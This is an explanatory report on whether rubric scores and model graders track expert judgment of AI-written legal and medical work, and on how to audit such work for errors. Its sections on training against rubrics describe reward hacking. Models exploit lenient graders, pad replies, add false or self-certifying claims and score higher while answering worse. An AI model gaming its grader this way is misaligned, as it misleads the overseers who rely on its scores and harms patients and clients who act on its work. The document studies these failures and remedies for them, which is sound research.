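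In the first two rows, paired comparison has a correlation of 0.908 even though a single lawyer is right only two thirds of the time, because each correlation pools the judgments of all the lawyers who compared a task's documents. There were 11 to 23 judgments for each pair of levels. If 15 lawyers judged independently and each had a two-in-three chance of being right, their majority would be right about 91% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores much less if the rubric does not reward the intended differences, because the average still reflects whatever the rubric does reward.

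That seems to be what happened. When the researchers compared two documents from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. In comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents, the excellent one received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Scores were not bunched near the maximum, and removing the deductions for faults made little difference to the lawyers' results.

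Deductions mattered more when GPT-5.4 graded with the same rubrics. It gave excellent documents more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which it ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%.

These results count against the rubrics only if the intended order reflects real quality, and the evidence for that is mixed. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. But the levels were created by instructing a model, and all six qualities rose and fell together. Real memos are more likely to be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The instructions may also have produced differences in style that lawyers could notice without weighing the legal content.

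Length is a more serious problem, because the document from the higher level was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality document in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, then sent the pairs back to lawyers who had judged the originals. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

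Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%). This estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only the length. But the longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case lawyers were right to prefer them.

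Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if length were balanced. That is slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different sets of documents, and length may also have helped the rubric scores. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order almost every time, so lawyers did not simply choose by length. As a grader, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended winner in 89% of pairs, which may reflect a stronger preference for length rather than better legal judgment.

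Experience did not help lawyers identify the intended order. The seven with at least 20 years in practice identified it in only 55.7% of paired comparisons and 50.6% of rubric comparisons. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but one would expect the most experienced lawyers to see real differences in quality at least as well as less experienced ones.

JudgmentBench therefore shows that these rubrics were poor at separating fairly similar documents by the same model. They might still separate a competent memo from a dangerous one. Paired comparison was also fast partly because the study had each lawyer compare the same three documents in turn, so they had already read them all by the last comparison.

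### The Polish appeals-board examination

Experts and model graders can also disagree widely when they use the same criteria. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a fictional case. The official committee marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using the correct legal analysis and criteria from the committee's documents.

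| Criterion | Maximum | Committee: GPT-4.1 / Claude 4 Sonnet / Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 / Claude 4 Sonnet / Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Flow of the reasoning | 10 | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
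| Total | 100 | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. A candidate also failed for any cardinal error, a mistake serious enough to disqualify the whole judgment. The committee found such errors in all three judgments. Claude's cited provisions that do not exist. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1's looked the most professional, but it misidentified the legal issue and addressed a problem that the case did not contain.

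Most of the gap comes from two criteria, legal provisions and facts, which together account for 47 to 50 points in each judgment. On language, GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1 and Claude only one point more than the committee did. GPT-4o applied the criteria badly where they required legal knowledge, even though it had been given the answer, so the choice of criteria does not seem to be the problem. It also barely distinguished between the judgments. Its scores had a range of 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

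The committee used the criteria too, so its review was not purely a judgment of the whole work. Its members also probably knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. There were only three judgments. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current grader might do much better. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether an explicit rule about cardinal errors would have changed GPT-4o's marks. The case shows why such a rule might be needed, since a sum of points can hide an error that disqualifies the whole judgment.

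### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools faced a related problem in the 1990s. In their clinical skills exams, a candidate interviews or examines an actor playing a patient while an examiner records on a checklist which questions the candidate asks and which steps they perform. Many examiners also give global ratings, which are broad judgments of qualities such as how well the candidate organised the interview.

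In 1999 Brian Hodges, Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family physicians in interviews with actors who portrayed psychiatric problems. The experienced physicians received the highest global ratings but scored lower than the students and trainees on the checklists. This is probably because experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and pursue it, so they ask fewer questions than students, who work through the whole list and collect a point for each item.

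A year earlier, Regehr and colleagues had found something similar with surgical trainees. Global ratings by expert examiners were more consistent across tasks than checklist scores and better distinguished levels of training. The global ratings did not improve when examiners also completed a checklist.

An examiner giving a global rating may mistake a confident manner for skill. But the results still matter for rubrics that mainly reward coverage. Yang and colleagues sampled 84 criteria from the BigLaw Bench rubrics and found that 80% corresponded to one of their six dimensions of quality, most often completeness. Under such a rubric, four sentences from an experienced lawyer telling the café owner what to do by 30 June could score lower than a longer memo that covers every clause of the lease.

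### When rubric scores and experts agree

Other studies have found closer agreement. Nagl describes BenGER, a German project in which a model graded solutions to legal cases against ten general criteria and a reference solution. Its grades correlated at 0.76 with the average grade of three blinded reviewers. On German court press releases, a model grader with five general criteria ranked ten AI systems in almost the same order as experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. On four US law-school exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. That last result is weaker evidence of validity, because the professor's grades may reflect the same rubric.

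Correlation also doesn't measure whether the grades are too high or too low overall. As Nagl points out, a grader could correlate perfectly with the experts while setting every grade three points too high. That would not affect a ranking, but it could decide whether someone passes.

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published the most prominent medical evidence in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared three general-purpose models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, using 500 HealthBench questions and 100 questions that clinicians had asked an AI system during their work. According to the article's published *Peer Review File*, 12 US clinicians rated the answers to these real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness,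 completeness, safety and clarity. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the HealthBench scores.

| System | HealthBench score | Clinicians' mean rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two systems, for a rank correlation of 0.9. All 12 clinicians rated the general-purpose models above the clinical products. This supports using HealthBench to tell strong systems from weaker ones, at least among these five, but it is much weaker evidence about individual answers. Clinicians' ratings of the same answer were usually within one point of each other, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20. Each system's average uses about 300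 ratings, so most of the random disagreement cancels out.

The first version of the study did not include the clinicians' ratings and relied on HealthBench and questions from medical licensing exams. One peer reviewer criticized it for "epistemic circularity" because OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers and another OpenAI model scored highest. The reviewer argued that even if no test questions had leaked, a model may score well because its developer's idea of a good answer shaped both the model and the benchmark. The researchers responded by adding the clinicians' ratings and replacing the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies.

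The reviewer accepted this as an improvement but pointed out that the three models on the panel were also the three general-purpose models being tested. The researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement. Blinded review provided a judgment from outside the companies whose models were competing, which agreement among model graders could not.

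The ratings also had problems. The clinicians scored four dimensions using a description of each score, so they too worked from a short rubric. The questions came from users of a GPT system at the hospital, and may be the kind that people prefer to ask a general-purpose model. The researchers left the length and layout of each system's answers unchanged, because these affect how useful an answer is in practice. OpenEvidence received its lowest rating, 2.84, for clarity. Clinicians who used OpenEvidence might also have recognised its format.

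### A second comparison with the opposite result

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reports the company's complaint that HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style. In an example the company gave, its answer scored 20% lower for lacking a particular email header.

Another blinded study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon reached the opposite conclusion. In it, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, each judging questions in their own specialty. Each system's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro close to zero. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness,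 quality of sources and ease of checking.

The physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, with a 14.1-point lead on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence had scored about 25 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench's rubrics. The two studies used different samples of questions and different versions of some models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that these physicians valued different qualities in an answer from those that earn points on the rubrics.

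OpenEvidence had a stake in the result. It helped collect the data and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers worked for the company (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, but less strongly.

Length may also have influenced this result. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won on accuracy more than half the time when its answer was longer. Since a longer answer is not necessarily more accurate, physicians may have taken length as a sign of care. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each submission, which leaves little time to check a claim against the medical literature.

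The choice of questions probably explains some of the conflict. Each study drew its real questions from users of one type of system, and that type won. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used the same scoring method for standardised and real clinical scenarios, yet OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten systems on the standardised ones and first on the real ones. A rubric that agrees with experts on one set of questions may therefore disagree with them on another.

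To test whether models could replace the physicians, Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.2). Combining the three models did not help, with an average correlation of −0.07. These correlations cover only four systems, so a small change in order can change them a lot. Even so, a developer who uses a model to make paired comparisons needs human experts to check it.

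### Expert opinion is also a proxy

Blinded experts can find faults that a rubric misses, but they judge the document, not what happens when someone uses it. Their first impressions may also be wrong. The Polish committee initially thought the models' judgments looked legally sound and discovered that they were unsound only by reading them closely, which a reviewer with two minutes might not have done. GDPval's reviewers took over an hour and still disagreed with one another in 29% of cases.

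Even a careful reviewer sees only part of the situation. A property lawyer can check whether a memo gives the right notice date, but not whether the café owner will understand it and act in time. A physician reading an answer on a screen can't examine the patient. In a study at two Nigerian clinics, doctors who reviewed the notes rated AI-assisted care plans more highly, while doctors who had seen the same patients found little or no improvement.

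## Does a rubric stay valid once a model is trained against it?

A rubric often becomes less valid once a model is trained against it. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers trained models to earn higher rubric scores, and the scores kept rising after other measures of quality had stalled or fallen. A rubric's agreement with experts before training is therefore only weak evidence that high scores after training indicate good work.

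### How training can break a correlation

Suppose the café owner's law firm trains its AI system on the five-criterion rubric for lease memos. The system writes several memos for each question and a model grader scores them. The training software then makes the system more likely to write memos like those that scored above the group's average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the score serves as the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as follows:

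reward = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / (total weight of all criteria)

HealthBench deducts points for a fault. This formula instead uses the absolute value of each negative weight and gives credit for avoiding the fault, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

A memo earns a reward of (8 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 25, or 0.84, if it explains the right to leave, gives the notice date, uses plain language and cites nothing false, but doesn't mention unpaid rent. To earn the other four points, the system learns to add, "Unpaid rent cancels your right to leave, but your deposit will cover anything you owe." The first half of the sentence meets the unpaid-rent criterion and raises the reward to 1. The second half is false, but no criterion covers it. An owner who believed it might skip a month's rent and lose her right to leave.

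Before training, the warning about rent may have been a good sign of quality, because memos that included it were usually based on a careful reading of the lease. But training rewards the warning whether or not the rest of the memo is sound.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with true quality on the original system's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true quality than the original. In one traffic simulation, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove much as people do. A system trained to raise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

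They also prove a limit on how much a correlation can guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the original system's results, and r is the original correlation. D measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed.

Selecting the highest-scoring of ten drafts gives a D of about 4.3 and, if scores follow a bell curve, raises the average score by about 1.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, true quality must then rise by at least 0.7 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. Training can change a system much more than this, so that it produces work it would almost never have produced before. D then becomes so large that the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement even with a correlation of 0.9. Quality may still improve,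 but the firm would need new evidence to know whether it had.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched a reference panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields.

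The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models judged unmet. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the share also rose by about 25 percentage points under the weak grader when the researchers trained models two and four times as large.

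These figures depend on the panel being right, and the panel was far from perfect. On a separate set of replies that medical and science experts had graded, its unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 against the experts' grades, compared with about 0.75 for the weak grader.

The model trained with the weak grader still improved on its starting point by some measures. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The weak grader's own scores did not reflect this decline and were still at or near their highest at the end. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316 on HealthBench.

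The graders' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of them, the grader gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required the café memo to give the deadline and say that notice must be in writing, either grader might accept the deadline alone. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the reply only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

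In these experiments, nobody could be sure in advance which errors a model would learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors by adding a 0.5 bonus to the reward whenever a reply had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tested four such biases on each of two task sets, one of them HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias between about step 70 and step 480. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's replies for training to reinforce it.

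Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when self-praise earned a bonus. Because the bonus was the only difference between the two runs, this comparison is stronger evidence that the bias caused the drop than a falling score in ordinary training would be. The comparison also shows why a grader's consistent biases matter more in training than in testing. A grader's slight preference for confident wording might change few rankings among ordinary replies, but training against that grader can make every reply confident.

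### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader can't fix a rubric that omits something important. To test for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged the replies with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

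The panel rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, without the rubrics. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical test questions: original → trained | HealthBench questions: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
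| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The trained model's replies were more complete but worse in most other ways. The training rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

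Replies also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As replies to a given question came to include more of the content the rubric rewarded, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not tend to rise. The trained model may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The additional errors could still harm a patient who acts on one.

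The declines were smaller on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues think this fits with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why judges who didn't see them also found smaller declines. A simpler explanation is that replies to HealthBench questions became only two thirds longer, while replies to the other questions nearly tripled in length.

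The judges without rubrics were language models, not practising doctors. Their instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a short, accurate reply above a longer one with several errors. Doctors might have valued the extra detail more, just as the lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to favour longer documents. Two ways of using the same models led to opposite conclusions, but this doesn't show which conclusion a profession would endorse.

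### A check against physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a professional standard by using physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the shared criteria, which record physicians' consensus on matters such as emergency referrals.

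When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for the case. One required the reply not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. A rise in the ordinary HealthBench score, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, can therefore hide a decline in how well a model handles the main decision.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria. Its scores are imprecise, since it had a macro-F1 of 0.62 in OpenAI's test of graders against physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. But a generally strict or lenient grader would have pushed both results in the same direction, so that kind of bias doesn't explain why one rose and the other fell.

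The researchers attribute the problem to adding up points. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused. A model can therefore make up for a missed decision with a few easy additions, just as the café memo that left out the notice date outscored the one that included it.

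To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related criteria, and gave credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it. The trained model then scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. Without grouping, making the replies 42% shorter raised the score only to 27.1. Adding up points therefore seems to cause part of the drop, and length alone very little of it. But even with grouping, the model scored far below its starting score of 54.1.

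When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate example replies from the same dataset, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3. Each example had the highest rubric score of six candidate replies. This fits the idea that choosing among a few drafts is safer than prolonged training against a score, but the score may have risen only because a better model wrote the examples.

The effect also varied by field. Two model judges that were given no rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it decided, and the other in 90%.

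### Can better rubrics or training methods prevent this?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics should resist gaming better than a single overall score, because separate criteria preserve information that a single score loses and are harder for a model to exploit all at once. There is some evidence that a rubric improves a grader's agreement with people before a model is trained against it, though this does not show that the rubric will stay valid during training. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes a grader for Yuanbao, an AI search product, that chooses the better of two sets of search results. The grader matched human verdicts on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, more than removing any other component.

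One remedy is to hide some of the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scored all replies to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while a reply that is good in many ways loses little. Hiding 60% worked worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a reply good.

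Another approach is to stop the most common kinds of criteria from dominating. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat replies into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. During ordinary training, the total score rose while the score for communication style stagnated and the score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The dimensions that improved carried much more of the weight. Xia and colleagues therefore compared replies within each dimension and gave every dimension equal influence.

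In the café rubric, 18 of the 20 positive points are for legal content and 2 are for plain language, so a system loses few points by becoming unreadable. Giving the two equal influence on the score would prevent that, but few lawyers would accept that plain language matters as much as all the legal content.

The table compares ordinary training with these remedies and with grouping criteria. For grouping, it shows the full method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which also rewrites each group as a single description and lists faults that cancel the group's credit.

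| Remedy | Standard | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding half the criteria | Hard HealthBench questions, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Hiding half the criteria | ResearchQA (research questions with rubrics), graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Balancing dimensions | HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Balancing dimensions | Arena-Hard (chat replies compared by a model) | 67.4 | 72.5 |
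| Balancing dimensions | GPQA Diamond (science questions with known answers) | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| Grouping criteria | Physicians' shared HealthBench criteria, graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.0 | 36.8 |

Only GPQA Diamond checks answers against a key. In every other row, a model applied a rubric or compared replies. No doctors or lawyers reviewed the work of the models trained with these remedies, and none of the training used legal tasks. The models were also small, so the gains may differ in size in the systems that professionals use.

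Stopping earlier might work better than hiding criteria. On ResearchQA, ordinary training peaked at 67.5, while training with half the criteria hidden averaged 57.4 late in the run. But to know when to stop, a developer has to measure quality with something other than the training grader. In the medical run, the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising.

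A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad replies that earned full marks and another revise the rubric to catch them. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether a reply named the capital of France, so a reply that named Paris but placed it in Asia earned full marks. On standard sets of paired replies, the revised rubrics picked the preferred reply 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. This approach finds only the flaws that the attacking model can exploit, and a model in training may find others.

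### Measuring validity again after training

A law firm that trains its system on the lease rubric should repeat its blinded review after training. The lawyers could compare memos from the old and new versions of the system on the same new questions. If the scores have risen but the lawyers prefer the older version's memos, the rubric no longer works for this system, even if its scores once matched their judgments. If the firm also sends clients the highest-scoring of several drafts, the lawyers should review the drafts selected this way.

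The firm should repeat the review at several points in training, because comparing only the first and last versions could miss a better one in between. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that is easier to obtain and can help choose when to do this. They measured how much more likely a model was to write certain replies when it could see the rubric than when it couldn't. This gap narrowed as the model learned what the rubric rewards, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal can therefore indicate that a model has begun to exploit a weak grader. But because the panel applied the same rubric, the signal has not been shown to detect anything the rubric leaves out.

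The review should also include enough memos with very high scores, because training pushes most of the work into that range. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight replies eventually earned full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the scores could no longer reflect any differences in quality between those replies. The model had also learned to add claims that its replies met the requirements, even when they lacked the explanation the user had asked for.

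An overall correlation can hide this problem. If bad memos score 30% and decent ones score 90%, the scores will correlate well with lawyers' judgments even if they don't separate decent memos from excellent ones. The firm could give lawyers pairs of memos that both scored above 90% and check whether they prefer the higher-scoring one more often than chance. Some weakening of agreement is normal in such a narrow range. But if the lawyers' preferences are unrelated to the scores, a rise from 92% to 97% is no evidence that the memos have improved. The firm should also have the lawyers check memos that scored 100% for serious errors, such as the false claim about the deposit, and add criteria for those errors before training again.

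## What do error audits of deployed legal and clinical work reveal?

Error audits of AI-drafted legal and clinical work regularly find serious mistakes, but the rates depend heavily on what the auditors count as an error. Almost none of the audited work had an independent rubric score, so the audits rarely show whether higher-scoring work contains fewer errors.

Unlike a blinded reviewer, an auditor looks up every decision a memo cites, and will find the invented one however well the memo reads.

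### How to run an error audit

Suppose the café owner's law firm has sent clients 10,000 AI-drafted memos over the past year. A model grader scored them all with the firm's rubric, and 8,000 scored at least 90%. The firm wants to know how many of those 8,000 contain a serious error.

The firm first has to decide whether to audit the AI system's drafts or the memos sent to clients. If lawyers correct the drafts before sending them, auditing the drafts measures the system's work, while auditing the sent memos measures what clients receive. The firm should then choose memos at random from the complete list rather than rely on complaints, because clients won't complain about a wrong date if they never learn it was wrong.

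The auditors, who should not know the scores, compare each claim with its source. They check dates and terms against the lease, and facts against the client's emails or a recording of the call. They look up court decisions in a legal database and check that each one is still good law. Omissions need a separate step, because checking the memo's claims doesn't reveal what it left out. An auditor can read the client's file and list what the memo has to cover before opening the memo.

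The firm also needs to define a serious error in writing before the audit starts. It might call an error serious if a client who relied on the memo could lose money or a legal right, and minor if it would only cause confusion. Severity then depends on potential harm, so a wrong notice date counts as serious even if the client gave notice early. Two auditors should check each memo separately, and a third can settle disagreements.

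### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose the auditors check a random sample of 300 of the 8,000 high-scoring memos and find a serious error in 9. The estimated rate is 3%, or about 240 of the 8,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 5.6%, or about 130 to 450 memos.

If auditors found no serious errors in a random sample of 300 memos, the firm could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%, which still allows 80 memos with serious errors. At a rate of 1%, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). When an audit finds no serious errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of memos checked, so the auditors would have to check about 3,000 memos and find none to bring it down to 0.1%.

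An audit of high-scoring memos alone can't show whether the score helps predict serious errors. Suppose the auditors also check 300 of the 2,000 lower-scoring memos and find serious errors in 27, or 9% (95% interval 6.3% to 12.8%). The 3% rate among high-scoring memos would then be a third of the rate among the others, so the firm could use the score to judge the risk of a serious error. If the lower-scoring memos also had a 3% rate, the score would be no help in judging that risk.

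To estimate the rate for all 10,000 memos, the firm has to weight each group by its size:

(8,000 × 3% + 2,000 × 9%) / 10,000 = 4.2%

Pooling the samples would give 36 out of 600, or 6%. That overstates the rate because lower-scoring memos make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the work.

Litigation lawyers already run audits like this. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use software to score a large collection for relevance so that they can set aside the low-scoring documents. They then read a random sample of those documents to check for relevant ones the software missed. The share that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

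Suppose the software discards 500,000 documents, and lawyers who read a random sample of 1,500 find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the software probably missed about 5,000 relevant documents. If it correctly identified 45,000 others, it found about 90% of the relevant documents, but if it identified only 5,000, it found about half, with the same elusion rate. A low rate can therefore look reassuring when relevant documents are rare, even if the software missed a large share of them. Rubric scores differ from relevance scores but need the same kind of test, in which people check a random sample without relying on the score.

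### Estimating the errors that auditors miss

Auditors overlook errors too. If two of them work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many. Suppose auditor A finds 30 errors, auditor B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Together they have found 36 different errors. B caught 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B catches 60% of all errors, the 24 that B found imply a total of 40:

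estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

About four errors would then have been missed by both auditors. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They tag some fish, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low when both auditors tend to miss the same errors, because it assumes that an error one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Both will probably notice a missing date, and both may overlook an overruled decision. Suppose the sample also contains 20 overruled decisions and neither auditor checks for later rulings. The true total would be 60, but the calculation would still give 40.

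Another approach is to plant known errors and count how many the auditor finds. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, did this to test AI systems that check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022, altered citations in half of them, and added 300 summaries of court rulings written by language models. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were actually wrong.

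GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. A law firm using a checker like this would have to correct the count for each type of error separately. If the checker found ten wrong page references, the real number would be about 19.

Planted errors also test only for the faults that someone thought to plant. Liu and colleagues planted five types: nonexistent cases, case names paired with another case's reference, wrong page references, altered quotations and claims that the cited case does not support. The overruled decision in the café owner's memo about email might fit none of these, because the decision is real and did support the claim.

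### Audits of legal research tools

In the best-known audit of legal AI, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to three commercial research tools, which have since changed, and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance so they could not later drop any that gave awkward results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

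The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as either of the others. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, refused to answer or answered incompletely on more than 60% of questions, so an audit that counted only false statements would have overstated its performance.

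Some of the errors were like the one in the café owner's memo. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

These rates don't show how often lawyers using the tools received bad answers. The researchers wrote the questions partly to expose weaknesses, and ordinary questions may be easier. The headline figures also don't separate errors that could lose a case from trivial ones.

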